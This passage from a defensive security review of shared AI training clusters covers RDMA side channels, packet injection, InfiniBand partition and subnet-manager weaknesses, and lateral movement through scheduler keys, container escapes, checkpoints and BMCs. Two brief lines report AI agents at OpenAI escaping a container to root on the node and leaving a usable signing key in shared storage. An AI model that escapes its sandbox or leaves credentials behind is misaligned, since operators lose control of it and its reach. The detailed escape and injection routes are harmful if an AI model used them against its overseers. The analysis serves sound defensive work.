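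Wang and colleagues also built a quota system that cut the loss in their tests from 94.5% to 0.08%. Part of it runs inside the tenant's own process, where a hostile tenant could tamper with it, so they also rely on a limit in the operating system. They describe the result as resource containment, not a security boundary. Kim and colleagues propose throttling abusive containers but have not built their design.

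Neither attack lets the tenant read the victim's memory, but both can still disrupt training, where one slow adapter may hold up the whole job. Both require the tenant and victim to share a physical adapter, so a developer can remove most of this risk by giving each job whole nodes.

Some information can also leak over scale-up links. *NVBleed* (2025) found that timing and performance counters on NVLink revealed how other applications were communicating, including across virtual machines on Google Cloud. This is closer to Pythia's result than to stealing a key, since the attacker observes patterns of activity and has to infer what they mean. The leak does not depend on RDMA, so better remote keys would not prevent it.

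### What forged packets add

RDMA packets carry the number of their destination queue pair, but on a reliable connection they don't carry the number of the queue pair that sent them. The receiving adapter relies on the sender's network address instead. This works as long as only one connection from that address leads to a given destination, but none of the adapters that Taranov and colleagues tested enforced this. Two users of the same adapter could therefore send packets that the receiver couldn't tell apart.

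This let an ordinary user, without root, inject packets into another user's connection, even if the victim was part of the operating system's kernel. The researchers assumed that both users shared an adapter without virtualisation, as is common in private clusters. Giving each user a virtual adapter with its own address would probably stop this attack, although it did not prevent the interference that Kim and colleagues measured.

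Queue pair numbers and packet sequence numbers might have made injection difficult, but they gave little protection. Taranov and colleagues examined 31 adapters of five models from Mellanox (now part of NVIDIA) and Broadcom. All assigned queue pair numbers in sequence, from a fixed starting point after each restart. The packet sequence number has about 16.8 million possible values, and the researchers could try them all in 1.6 seconds on a 25 Gb/s adapter.

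An attacker on a different machine also has to spoof the victim's network address, which requires root access on the attacker's machine. *ReDMArk* had already shown this form of injection on RoCE, and *NeVerMore* extended it to InfiniBand. IPsec, a standard way to encrypt and authenticate traffic between machines, stops this attack. But it didn't stop injection by an ordinary user on the victim's own node, because both users' packets passed through the same protected channel.

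Injection is dangerous partly because some RDMA messages don't need a remote key. A program can set aside buffers for incoming messages, and the adapter fills them with whatever arrives on the connection. Taranov and colleagues used this to attack remote storage, where a client sends read and write commands to a server as messages. An unprivileged user gained access to a remote disk and could alter its data directly, bypassing file permissions. Checkpoints stored on such a disk would also have been exposed.

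Forged packets are less useful for copying memory directly. In the tests by an ordinary user, the attacker's connection never received an acknowledgement from the target, apparently because the replies went to the real connection. Injection is therefore a more direct threat to the integrity of data than to its secrecy. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, who proposed an encrypted version of the protocol called sRDMA, warn that changing memory that contains program code could also let an attacker run code on the other machine, and so move laterally. This is probably rare, because most programs have no reason to make such memory writable over the network.

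Disrupting a connection is easier. An attacker with root cut one connection from 2,713 MB/s to 0.04 MB/s by forging the packets that tell a sender to slow down. An ordinary user who knew the secret values that protect disconnect requests could also end a connection between two other machines. Consecutive values usually differed by a single bit, so the researchers could find them within an hour if they had a login on one of the machines.

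| Finding | Position it needs | Adapters tested | Repair the researchers propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning which data another client reads (*Pythia*) | Peer | ConnectX-4 and three others | Various, mostly specific to RDMA |
| Access to memory with a predicted key (*ReDMArk*) | Usually a peer | InfiniBand and RoCE adapters | Several measures for existing networks |
| Injection from the victim's own node (*NeVerMore*) | Ordinary user sharing the adapter | Up to ConnectX-6 Dx | The sender's queue pair number in each packet, or an authenticated transport |
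| Injection from another node (*ReDMArk*, *NeVerMore*) | Root on that node | Up to ConnectX-6 Dx | IPsec between nodes |
| Forged disconnect requests (*NeVerMore*) | Ordinary user who has the secret values | ConnectX-6 Dx | Accepting requests only from a reserved connection, and verifying them |
| Slowing a neighbour (Kim and colleagues; Wang and colleagues) | Tenant sharing the adapter | BlueField-3; ConnectX-6 | Throttling or quotas |

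### Do the results apply to today's AI clusters?

The most worrying results, on predictable keys and injection, are also the oldest. The newest adapter in *NeVerMore* is the ConnectX-6 Dx, while the 400 Gb/s adapters in the example cluster would be at least a generation later. Kim and colleagues tested BlueField-3, which contains a ConnectX-7 that can reach 400 Gb/s, so their results are good evidence that interference persists on recent hardware. They did not test for predictable keys or injection because they deliberately excluded protocol weaknesses from their study. Wang and colleagues repeated only an interference attack. Heer and colleagues call the protocol's checks insufficient, but they cite the earlier research and add no new test of commercial adapters.

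No one seems to have published a repeat of the key-prediction or injection tests on ConnectX-7 or later, so newer adapters may not have all the same weaknesses. A manufacturer could make keys and queue pair numbers less predictable in new firmware or a new adapter, perhaps without much publicity. But it could not add the sender's queue pair number to every packet on its own, because adapters from different manufacturers have to agree on the packet format. Taranov and colleagues say their more robust repairs would require changes to the InfiniBand architecture. Without evidence of such a change, an assessor should probably assume that the missing sender number is still a problem, and ask the manufacturer whether the keys are still predictable.

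The record on fixes is mixed. Tsai and colleagues reported their findings to Mellanox, but that doesn't mean Mellanox fixed the problems. In September, *CVE-2019-11184 hardware* (Mealing, 2019) recorded another RDMA side channel for the software company Red Hat. This one, NetCAT, involved a feature that lets a network adapter place data directly in a processor's cache. Red Hat closed the entry as "WONTFIX" about six hours later. That may only mean it had no suitable software fix, since the flaw was in hardware that Red Hat doesn't make.

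Some defences existed, but administrators rarely used them. When Taranov and colleagues reported that one user could use up all of a machine's RDMA connections, adapter makers pointed to a Linux feature that limits the RDMA resources each group of programs can use. Few administrators knew about it. Wang and colleagues find the feature too coarse even now, because it counts queue pairs, memory regions and other objects together and can't set a separate limit for each.

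None of these attack studies focused on accelerator memory, but GPUDirect RDMA lets other machines access it with the same kind of remote key. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* describes, as future work, an extension in which a compute node gives the storage server the addresses and keys of its GPU buffers, and the server writes training data directly into them. In such a system, an intruder on the storage server would hold valid keys to accelerator memory on every node it was serving, and would not need to predict or forge them.

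Communication libraries such as NVIDIA's NCCL, which carry out operations like AllReduce, set up connections and distribute remote keys automatically, so the developer may never see a key or decide who gets one. The number of machines that hold keys to a worker's memory then depends largely on how the job communicates.

AllReduce often arranges workers in a ring, where each worker sends data only to the next. In the example cluster of 1,024 nodes, a compromised node in a single ring would hold keys to buffers on perhaps one or two neighbouring nodes. Some models use a mixture of experts, in which different parts of the model handle different pieces of the input and any worker may need to send data to any other. If one group of these workers covered the whole cluster, the compromised node could hold keys to buffers on all 1,023 other nodes, though real groups are often much smaller for speed.

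Those keys don't necessarily give access to the memory that holds the model. A library may copy data through its own small buffers and register only those, in which case an honest set-up exposes only the data passing between workers at that moment. Or it may register the program's buffers directly, which is faster because it avoids the extra copy but may expose much more to every peer with a key. An assessor can therefore learn a good deal about a job's exposure from which memory the library registers and how many workers receive the keys.

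## How are tenants kept apart on a shared fabric?

An intruder can use a remote key only if the fabric delivers the intruder's packets to the machine that issued the key. Operators of shared clusters therefore try to stop one tenant's packets from reaching another tenant's nodes. InfiniBand does this with partitions, while RoCE relies on Ethernet switch rules. Either can stop a tenant with root access, but InfiniBand needs several extra protections that a basic installation may lack.

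### InfiniBand partitions

Every InfiniBand data packet carries a 16-bit partition key in its header. Fifteen of the bits identify the partition, and the remaining bit shows whether membership is full or limited. Full members can exchange packets with everyone in the partition, but limited members can exchange them only with full members. When many machines need the same service but have no reason to contact each other, the server can be a full member and its clients limited members.

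The InfiniBand partition key crosses the network unencrypted and has only 32,768 possible values, so protection depends on preventing a machine from using a key it wasn't given. NVIDIA's security guidelines describe InfiniBand keys as access tokens that play no part in cryptographic operations, although an NVIDIA post aimed at cloud providers describes tenants on one fabric as "cryptographically and logically separated".

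Each adapter checks packets against a table of the partitions its node belongs to. A program can choose an entry from the table when it opens a connection, but can't supply its own partition key. The switch port next to the adapter can hold a matching table and drop any packet that doesn't fit, in either direction. The switch's check matters more when the tenant has root, because the adapter is inside the tenant's server. It also stops forbidden packets before they cross the fabric and slow down other traffic.

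According to the guidelines, the switch's check is optional. The open-source subnet manager in AlmaLinux turns it on by default in both directions, but an assessor should confirm that it is still on.

A new fabric may have no internal boundaries. Every adapter and switch belongs to a default partition, through which the subnet manager and other services reach them. According to NVIDIA's manual for its fabric management software, adapters join this partition as full members by default, so any node can send packets to any other. The subnet manager also gives every adapter full membership if it can't find or read its partition file, so losing that file would let all nodes reach each other instead of stopping traffic.

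Los Alamos National Laboratory tried partitions on a test cluster to merge two unclassified networks and save on hardware. Coulter (2014), in *L M N O P Keys*, describes eight compute nodes in two partitions of four. When staff queried the subnet manager, it returned a route between two nodes in the same partition but none between the partitions. The test didn't establish what would happen to a forged packet, and some programs needed workarounds before they would use the new partitions.

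### The subnet manager

Partitions are only as reliable as the subnet manager that fills in the partition tables. The subnet manager also assigns addresses, calculates routes and configures the switches to forward packets along them. *Vulnerability Assessment of InfiniBand Networking* (Schmitt, Graham and colleagues, 2019) compares it to a Windows domain controller, the server that manages accounts and permissions in many office networks.

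The subnet manager has to reach a new machine over the fabric before it can assign that machine to a partition, and NVIDIA notes that the manager's configuration packets are exempt from partition checks. A node that could forge these packets could therefore change the partition boundaries around itself. The main obstacle is the management key, a 64-bit number required to change any of a device's settings.

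Schmitt and colleagues tested what an intruder could do from one machine on a network of three desktop computers and a switch. A host could cut the subnet manager off from the network, after which a standby manager took over in about ten seconds. They did not build a malicious manager, but if the only standby had been malicious, it would have gained control. They used generic equipment and software and described no special hardening, so their result is better evidence about basic installations than about carefully protected ones.

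At Los Alamos, a feature meant to speed up communication between nodes created a similar risk. It worked only if ordinary users could send management packets, which administrators normally reserve for themselves. Coulter warned that users could then flood the network or disable ports, including the subnet manager's own, and that a rogue subnet manager could take over. Her remedy was to set management keys.

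### How Oracle protects InfiniBand from its customers

Oracle had to deal with these weaknesses when it began renting out servers with NVIDIA's GB200 accelerators on InfiniBand. Each customer's cluster gets its own partition. A node is a full member of that partition but only a limited member of the default partition, where it can reach the subnet manager but not other customers. When a customer gives up a server, Oracle's control system removes it from the customer's partition. It also regularly compares its own records with the subnet manager's settings.

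This arrangement depends on the hardware identifiers that Oracle found a customer with root could change. *InfiniBand Fabric and Userland Attacks* (Warren, 2012) demonstrated spoofing of these identifiers before NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* called it "nearly impossible". NVIDIA's own guidelines also acknowledge that an untrusted adapter could report a false identifier, or even present itself as a switch.

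Warren took the victim's machine offline before using its identifier. Schmitt and colleagues considered this unrealistic because an intruder on one host usually can't shut down another. They also thought it unclear how a subnet manager would react to such a change on a live network. Oracle and NVIDIA now partly answer that question. The manager detects the duplicate identifier and isolates both adapters, which keeps the attacker out of the victim's partition but also disconnects the victim.

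Oracle's solution is a fixed topology file that lists the identifier the subnet manager should find at each switch port. Oracle records the identifiers in the factory. If one turns up at the wrong port, the manager disables only that port, so the adapter that really owns the identifier stays connected. This works because a customer with root can change an adapter's identifier but can't move its cable to another port. Oracle has to update the file after every repair or replacement, but it has automated this.

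To guard against false subnet managers, Oracle gives every switch and adapter its own management key and changes the keys daily. Oracle says most operators use a single key for the whole network, so one leaked key would expose every device. Oracle's subnet manager also runs at the highest priority, and handing control to another manager requires a separate key.

The management key can stop protecting a device when the real manager is absent. NVIDIA explains that a device that receives a wrong key reports it and waits for the manager to respond. If the waiting period ends without a response, the device stops enforcing the key so that a new manager can take over. Operators can make the waiting period infinite, but this may make it harder to recover from a fault. Oracle addresses the manager's absence with adapter firmware that stops the customer's operating system from sending the type of configuration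 packet the manager uses. Oracle locks this setting with a private key before it hands over the server, so a customer with root can't turn it off.

The block doesn't cover every management message, because nodes legitimately need information from the manager, such as routes. A hostile customer could send so many requests that the manager couldn't process anyone else's. Oracle therefore limits the number of messages from each node and from all nodes together. It also requires another key for sensitive requests, such as those for hardware identifiers.

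Several of these protections run in the adapter's firmware, so a customer who could replace the firmware could remove them. Oracle configures its adapters to accept only firmware with a valid signature. If that check failed, the switch would still enforce the partitions, and the topology file and device keys would still apply. A signature doesn't protect against a flaw in the genuine firmware, so the checks outside the customer's server remain important.

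### Evidence from outside Oracle

All of this comes from Oracle's description of its own product, which includes no test results. The design is plausible because it closely follows NVIDIA's (2025) guidelines for InfiniBand, which recommend a separate partition for each tenant, limited membership of the default partition, and new management keys every 24 hours. But following these guidelines doesn't prove that the controls work on every machine in a large and changing fleet, and independent tests of Oracle's fabric seem to be lacking.

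Oracle's documents also seem inconsistent about partitions. *InfiniBand Security*, Oracle's guidance for its servers, warns that partitioning does not protect an InfiniBand fabric and that a fabric is only as secure as its least secure host. That guidance concerns virtual machines sharing a host, rather than whole servers rented to tenants. Both positions make sense if partitions separate ordinary traffic but need other controls to protect the manager and identifiers they depend on.

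*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), a security review of companies that rent out GPU clusters, provides some independent evidence about other providers. Hedgehog, a networking company, reports that the review's tests found providers with misconfigured InfiniBand keys. At one provider, a single tenant could see 532 hostnames and endpoints on the fabric. That would help an intruder find other machines, though it wouldn't by itself let them read those machines' memory. Hedgehog has an interest in the result, which it presents as confirming its own warnings about configuring networks by hand.

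NVIDIA also says its isolation features "remain underutilized" because InfiniBand is less widely understood than Ethernet, and that even a minor configuration error can expose a tenant's data. It now offers ready-made security profiles. The basic profile for multi-tenant clouds sets up partitions, but only a hardened version includes the full set of management keys and the rate limits. A provider that chose the basic profile could have correct partitions but a poorly protected subnet manager.

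Oracle's design isn't necessarily typical, so a customer who wants comparable protection should ask whether the provider uses a fixed topology file, separate management keys for each device, and partition checks at the switch. Assigning each tenant a partition key is not enough on its own.

### Admission on RoCE

Oracle's earlier AI clusters use RoCE, and their switches use the 802.1X standard to authenticate a server before carrying any of its traffic. According to Red Hat's *Configuring Infiniband interfaces for RoCE on Oracle OCI bare metal shapes*, customers need a helper program from Oracle to set up this authentication. Oracle's control system assigns the server to a cluster and configures its switch port for that cluster. The network then enforces the separation, so Oracle doesn't have to trust software on the customer's machine.

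NVIDIA argues that InfiniBand partitions are stronger than VLANs, the usual way to divide an Ethernet network, because hardware enforces the partitions and VLANs are "software constructs". That distinction matters less in Oracle's case, since the network enforces the separation in both designs. The bigger difference is that Oracle keeps its RoCE authentication and control systems off the fabric, while an InfiniBand subnet manager has to work over it. RoCE therefore avoids much of the problem of false subnet managers.

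802.1X only controls whether a machine may join the network. It does not authenticate the individual RDMA requests that the machine sends afterward. An intruder who takes over a legitimate node after it has joined can send packets to any other node in the same cluster and may be able to forge addresses there.

### Other operators and scale-up links

*Isambard-AI* (2024) describes a supercomputer built for AI whose Slingshot network divides users' traffic into virtual networks, much as InfiniBand does with partitions. Each packet for remote memory access carries a label, and the network hardware keeps traffic with different labels apart.

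Tenants can be separated more finely, by individual RDMA connection. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025), a paper on bringing Slingshot to Kubernetes, describes a research system called Bedrock that registers each connection. Programmable switches forward packets only between registered parties, and a program on each host checks which process is using the connection. An intruder with root on a host could presumably tamper with that program, but not with the check at the switch.

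Cloud companies can also enforce rules on a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors. *SADRA* (2026) cites Amazon's Nitro and NVIDIA's BlueField as deployed systems that keep security functions outside the host software's control. The card can check every remote request even when the customer has root on the server. The operator then depends on the card's software being sound, as Oracle does with its adapters.

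Scale-up links need their own boundaries, because NVLink traffic doesn't pass through the InfiniBand switches. Oracle's account of isolation covers only the RDMA fabric. There is little public evidence about isolation between tenants on rack-scale NVLink, and *NVBleed* found timing leaks across virtual machines, which is a reason for caution. The simplest precaution is to give all the servers that share a set of links to one tenant.

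### Partitions in the example cluster

With no partitions, each of the 1,024 nodes in the example cluster can address the other 1,023, which makes 1,024 × 1,023 ÷ 2, or 523,776, permitted pairs. If the operator divides the cluster into 16 partitions of 64 nodes, each node can address only 63 others. Each partition has 2,016 pairs, so the total falls to 32,256, about 6% of the original. A node can send packets to any node it can address, but reading that node's memory also requires a connection and a remote key.

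Real clusters usually share some services, such as storage. Suppose the operator adds one server that belongs to every partition. This adds 1,024 pairs, one for each node, and raises the total only slightly, to 33,280. But an intruder who moves from a node to that server can then address every node in the cluster, just as in the flat version.

| Arrangement | Machines one node can address | Permitted pairs | Other nodes an intruder can address after also taking over a server |
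|---|---|---|---|
| No partitions | 1,023 | 523,776 | No server in this version |
| 16 partitions | 63 | 32,256 | No server in this version |
| 16 partitions and one shared server | 64 | 33,280 | 1,023 |
| 16 partitions, each with its own server | 64 | 33,280 | 63 |

The last two arrangements have the same number of permitted pairs, but a compromised server has very different consequences in each, which an assessor who only counted pairs would miss. The assessor would learn more by finding the machines that belong to several partitions and judging how hard they would be to take over. If an intruder on a node had a 10% chance of taking over the shared server (an invented figure), the average number of other nodes the intruder could address would rise from 63 to 159.

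The Los Alamos test cluster had this weakness on a small scale. It had eight compute nodes and four nodes that connected to outside file systems, and Coulter's configuration put those four in both partitions. An intruder could address seven of the other 11 nodes from a compute node and all 11 from a shared node.

Limited membership can stop clients from addressing each other, but it wouldn't solve the problem because the server has to be able to answer all of them. A separate server for each partition would help, but it would require more hardware and perhaps several copies of the same data. Operators can also make a shared server harder to attack, as on *Isambard-AI*, where users can't run their own code on the storage servers. An intruder might still exploit a flaw in the storage software or steal an administrator's credentials.

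The subnet manager is an even more sensitive shared machine. It can reach every node and redraw the partitions, so an intruder who took it over could undo the segmentation. An intruder could do the same from any system that can change the manager's configuration. Oracle allows only a protected internal process to make those changes.

### Inside a single training job

These figures apply only if the cluster runs many separate jobs. If one training job uses all 1,024 nodes, the operator would normally put them all in one partition so they can exchange gradients. Each node can then address the other 1,023 again, even if nobody outside the job can reach them.

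In principle, the operator could divide the job further by giving each pair of nodes that communicate its own partition. If the workers form a single ring, only 1,024 pairs of neighbouring nodes need to connect, about 0.2% of the pairs in the flat cluster. But the partitions would have to change whenever the job's communication pattern changed, and a mixture-of-experts model might need connections between most of the nodes. The software would also have to choose the right partition for every connection, which was already awkward at Los Alamos with only two partitions.

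None of the operators discussed here describes dividing a job in this way. Their partitions protect a model from other customers and other teams' jobs, but an intruder on one of its training nodes is already in the same partition as all the other nodes training it.

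## How can a compromise spread through the systems that run the cluster?

Partitions control which nodes can exchange packets over the fabric, but the scheduler, the shared storage and the management network usually serve nodes in every partition. An intruder who can misuse one of them can spread without using RDMA. Researchers have moved through orchestration software, containers and storage on working AI services, while the evidence on the management network mostly shows what the hardware allows. In most of these routes, the decisive step is gaining root on a node from an ordinary job running there, because root gives the intruder credentials that work elsewhere.

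### The scheduler's shared key

Slurm must identify the user who sent a request before it starts a job. Most Slurm clusters use MUNGE for this, a small program on each machine that issues and checks credentials naming the user. SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins*, part of Slurm's official documentation, requires every host in the cluster to hold the same secret key. Any machine that can check a credential can therefore make one. SchedMD's *Quick Start Administrator Guide* also tells administrators to keep user IDs identical across the cluster, so a credential made on one node identifies the same user on all the others.

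Ordinary users can't read the key, but an intruder with root on one node could read it, make credentials in any user's name, and have Slurm start programs wherever that user may run jobs. The intruder wouldn't need to find a flaw in Slurm or in a second node.

In February 2026 MUNGE's maintainer announced a flaw that could let an attacker with access to a machine running MUNGE obtain the key, even without root. According to the notice on Openwall (2026), a site for security announcements, the flaw was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. It affected versions 0.5 to 0.5.17, and version 0.5.18 fixed it. A security audit had found the flaw, and there was no sign that anyone had exploited it. Wickberg, who directs Slurm's system software at NVIDIA, told administrators to treat it like a flaw that gives local users root.

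Advice differed on whether to replace the key. OSG (2026), a consortium for shared research computing, recommended replacing it everywhere as a precaution, although this meant stopping MUNGE across the cluster and disrupting jobs. Wickberg advised sites that patched promptly not to replace it, because they couldn't do so safely while the cluster was running. His advice makes sense if nobody stole the key before the patch. But a stolen key still works after the patch, so OSG's advice seems safer for a cluster that holds a valuable model and runs code from many sources.

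Slurm's newer built-in authentication makes keys easier to replace. Since version 24.05, administrators can keep several keys in one file, give them expiry dates and change them without restarting the whole cluster at once. This shortens the useful life of a stolen key. The same number of machines still hold a key, because the only algorithm Slurm allows here uses the same secret to make and check credentials. Giving each tenant a separate scheduler with its own key would limit the damage more, but would make it harder for the operator to move nodes between tenants.

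Slurm also has ordinary software flaws. Wickberg lists security fixes from September 2026 in *Slurm versions 26.05.4, 25.11.8, and 25.05.9 are now available*. One fix addressed a missing credential check when Slurm copied shared program files to nodes. Another stopped operators, who have limited administrative rights, from altering full administrators' accounts. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-43904* (2026) describes an earlier flaw that let an account coordinator promote a user to administrator. Another of the September flaws was in a process that runs on the compute nodes and, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-65108*, can have root permissions. Debian had fixed its newer releases but still listed an older one as vulnerable, so an assessor should check which version is installed.

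Users can sometimes avoid the scheduler by logging in to a compute node directly over SSH. An optional Slurm component, pam_slurm_adopt, blocks these logins unless the user has a job on that node, as an administrator explains in slurm-users' *pam_slurm_adopt not working for all users* (2021). This would hinder an intruder who had only a stolen SSH key, but one who had the scheduler's key could start a job on the node first.

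### What a worker's account may do

Kubernetes runs programs in pods, groups of one or more containers that share a network connection. A program in a pod can identify itself to Kubernetes with a service account, and by default Kubernetes places that account's token inside the pod. Any code running in the pod, including a poisoned library, can use the token. The token is of little use to an intruder if the account has no rights, but if the account can read other programs' secrets or start new pods, the intruder may be able to take over the whole cluster.

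Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* recommends turning off the access token that Kubernetes gives each pod automatically. It also recommends reviewing permissions regularly, because some let an account gain further rights. The review should include deleted accounts, because anyone who can create a new user with a deleted user's name inherits any permissions left behind. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* likewise recommends granting only the permissions a task needs. This should be fairly easy for a training worker, which has to read data, compute and save checkpoints but rarely needs to send commands to Kubernetes.

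Such limits would have restricted what an attacker could do with the connector's credential at Hugging Face in 2026, but they do little to protect a Ray cluster that accepts jobs from anyone.

### Why containers are weaker on GPU nodes

A container shares the kernel of the node it runs on, whereas a virtual machine has its own. A flaw in the shared kernel, or in the software that sets up containers, can therefore let an attacker who controls one container gain root on the node.

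GPUs add to the risk because a container that uses one needs the host's driver files and devices. Operators commonly use the NVIDIA Container Toolkit to provide them. Part of the toolkit runs on the host with high privileges while it prepares a container whose contents may come from an untrusted source.

Wiz, a cloud security company, reported a critical flaw in the toolkit to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA fixed it 25 days later in version 1.16.2. *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024), an alert from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, classes the flaw, CVE-2024-0132, as a time-of-check to time-of-use error, meaning that something could change after the software checked it but before the software used it. An attacker who controlled a container image, the packaged file from which a container starts, could gain full access to the host. The flaw didn't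 affect operators who used the Container Device Interface, a different method of connecting devices.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* described a second critical flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in July 2025. The flaw was in a privileged set-up step and again gave root on the host to anyone who controlled the image. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* lists its severity as 9.0 out of 10. Version 1.17.8 fixed the flaw, and operators who couldn't update at once could turn off the affected step.

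Keeping a node off the internet would not have prevented either attack, because the malicious code arrives inside an image that the operator or a user chooses to run. Wiz therefore advises operators to put at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, around code they don't trust. Wiz sells security products, but two critical flaws in the same component within ten months support its advice. The intrusion at OpenAI also supports it, since agents there used a Linux flaw unrelated to the toolkit to get from a container to root on the node.

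### From one customer's job to another's data

Wiz researchers also tested what a customer could reach on AI services that run many customers' code on shared machines. In all four cases below, they began with an action the service allowed, such as uploading a model or starting a training job.

| Service | Foothold | What the researchers could reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, published April 2024 | An uploaded model, and separately an application | Secrets in the cluster; other customers' container images | Pods could take on their node's identity; a shared image store had overly broad write access |
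| Replicate, reported January 2024 | A model in a container | Other customers' prompts and results | One queue served many customers |
| SAP AI Core, reported January 2024 | A training job | Administrator rights on the cluster; customers' cloud credentials | Internal services required no login |
| DigitalOcean, presented 2025 | A container on a GPU node | A list of more than 700 nodes; stored secrets | The node's credentials had broad rights |

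The Hugging Face case began with a model file that ran code when the service loaded it. Wiz found that the pod could obtain the identity of the node it ran on, which had more rights than the pod, and used that identity to read secrets in the cluster. Wiz proposed blocking pods from reaching the cloud service that gives a node its identity.

Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how researchers reached the queue at Replicate from a container that was not privileged and had no service account, two of the usual precautions. The container shared a network connection with a neighbouring container that had already logged in to the queue, so the researchers could read and change requests there. They demonstrated this on another account of their own, and Replicate fixed the problem. Removing a pod's token is worthwhile, but the operator also has to examine what the pod can reach over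 the network.

SAP's service had the most serious failure. According to Wiz's *SAPwned*, the researchers first got past restrictions on their job's network traffic, then found six file shares that held customers' code and training data and required no credentials. A deployment service on the same network also accepted commands without a login, which gave the researchers administrator rights over the cluster. SAP fixed the first flaw on 16 February 2024, but the researchers bypassed the fix 12 days later using two new flaws. SAP finished the repairs in May. Wiz concluded that hardened internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident.

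Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) used the 2024 toolkit flaw to escape from their container at DigitalOcean. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* reports that they then found Kubernetes credentials on the node. The credentials let them list 700 nodes, though this does not show that they could run programs on all of them. The credentials also let them read a stored secret belonging to their own test account, and they describe models, source code and customers' secrets as within reach. They used the same flaw at Replicate, where the node held a password for a central database.

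The companies' repairs make the findings credible. The findings are less useful for estimating how common such weaknesses are, because Wiz chose which services to test and may not have published unsuccessful attempts. A laboratory that trains its own models on a private cluster also runs less code from outsiders, but it could have the same internal weaknesses, perhaps worse ones if its engineers rely on the perimeter for security.

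### Files that carry an intruder to other nodes

Shared storage can spread a compromise as well as expose data. On many clusters, a user's home directory is the same on every node and contains scripts, settings and sometimes SSH keys. If an intruder changes a script from one node, it changes on all of them, and the altered version runs on whichever node the user next starts it. The intruder has to wait for the user to run the script, but fabric partitions don't stop this spread because the script arrives through storage.

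Model files in the pickle format, which PyTorch has long used, can also contain code that runs when someone loads them. When Wiz tested Hugging Face, the platform scanned pickle files and marked some as dangerous, but still ran them because many users depended on the format. Safetensors, a newer format, stores the model's numbers without executable code.

A checkpoint in an unsafe format would be a particularly effective way to spread a compromise. If an intruder could overwrite it, every node that loaded it after the next hardware failure might run the intruder's code. On a large cluster, that failure could come within a day. This is an inference from how the format works, as Wiz did not try it on a training run. A format that holds only data would block this route. Checking a signature before loading would also reveal changes to the model itself, provided the intruder couldn't sign files.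 The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) recommends protecting checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system, with strong access and integrity controls.

Container images carry the same risk. In tests at Hugging Face and SAP, Wiz researchers gained write access to image stores that other parts of each service used. An intruder with that access could replace an image, and the scheduler would distribute it. Operators can prevent this by allowing only the build system to write to the store and by having nodes reject unsigned images.

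Credentials are often easier to steal from files than from memory, and they may work long after the job that needed them has ended. The signing key that OpenAI's agents left in shared storage remained usable after those agents had shut down. A token that expires with its job would be less useful to a thief, especially if it gives access only to that job's data. Operators who issue short-lived tokens also need to protect the key that signs them, since anyone who has it can issue more.

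### Management processors and firmware

A BMC controls how its server boots, so an attacker who takes over the BMC can also take over the operating system without an account on it.

Reinstalling the node may not remove such an intruder, because it replaces only the software on the disk, and the start-up firmware is normally in a separate memory chip on the motherboard. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious code in the firmware can survive a wiped operating system, a new disk and a factory reset. A tenant who rents a whole server might have enough access to plant such code, so the operator has to verify the firmware before giving the machine to the next customer.

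A compromise of the management network can spread widely because the network connects to every server's BMC. A cluster also tends to have many servers of the same model with the same firmware, so a flaw or shared password that gives access to one BMC may give access to all of them. The Foundation for American Innovation calls the management network a "blast radius multiplier" and recommends treating it as Tier 0, the category for systems whose compromise gives control over the rest.

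There is less evidence for this route than for containers. Guo and Tomlinson cite research on BMCs that found leaked credentials, insecure remote interfaces, memory flaws and ways to move from the controller to the server, but they don't describe an intruder spreading across an AI cluster through BMCs. Even so, precautions add fairly little burden because management traffic is light and doesn't slow down training. The operator can stop BMCs from contacting each other, accept commands only from a guarded gateway and give each BMC its own password. A hardware root of trust, a tamper-resistant component that checks firmware before it runs, guards against an intruder persisting in the firmware.

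Many servers have an internal channel between the operating system and the baseboard management controller (BMC), so blocking network access to the BMC doesn't fully protect it. An attacker with root on the server may be able to change the BMC's settings through this channel. If the BMCs can contact each other, the attacker may then be able to reach the management network from one compromised node.

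### One foothold in the example cluster

Suppose the 1,024-node cluster runs 16 jobs for 16 teams, each on its own 64 nodes, and each team has one checkpoint in shared storage. A poisoned library gives an intruder control of a container in one team's job. The cluster is poorly protected, and these permissions form the edges of a graph:

- **Team account:** from the container, the intruder can start jobs on the team's 64 nodes and read or change its files.
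- **Container escape:** a flaw in the container software leads from the container to root on its node.
- **Scheduler key:** root can read the shared key and start jobs as any user on any node.
- **Storage identity:** root can pose as any user to the file servers and alter other teams' checkpoints, which are in a format that can run code.
- **Management access:** root can reach the node's own BMC and, through it, all the others.

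| Edge removed | Other nodes where the intruder could eventually run code | Checkpoints within reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,023 | 16 |
| Team account | 1,023 | 16 |
| Container escape | 63 | 1 |
| Scheduler key | 1,023 | 16 |
| Storage identity | 1,023 | 16 |
| Management access | 1,023 | 16 |
| Scheduler key, storage identity and management access together | 63 | 1 |

Removing the container escape reduces the intruder's reach the most, because all three routes to the other teams require root access on the first node. Removing only one of those routes does not change the totals, because the intruder can take another.

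In practice, an operator can only make each step less likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that the intruder has a 20% chance of escaping the container and that each of the three later routes works half the time, independently of the others. At least one route then works 87.5% of the time, so the intruder has a 17.5% chance of reaching the other teams. Closing one route lowers this only to 15%, but halving the chance of an escape lowers it to 8.75%.

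Running each job in its own virtual machine makes escape harder, but the protection depends on which credentials the operator puts inside. If the virtual machine runs a complete Slurm node, it also contains the shared key, and an intruder needs only root inside the virtual machine to read it. Root is also enough to exploit a storage connection that lets root pose as any user. These credentials have to stay outside the virtual machine or work only for the team using it.

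The calculation changes if the intruder has root from the start, as a tenant renting whole servers might. The operator then has no container escape to remove and has to close all three later routes. The calculation also changes if one team's job fills the cluster, because the intruder can then reach all 1,023 other nodes and the only checkpoint with the team account alone. Removing the escape would still deny the intruder root, but it would no longer reduce the number of nodes or checkpoints within reach.

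## Why do ordinary security tools see so little inside the fabric?

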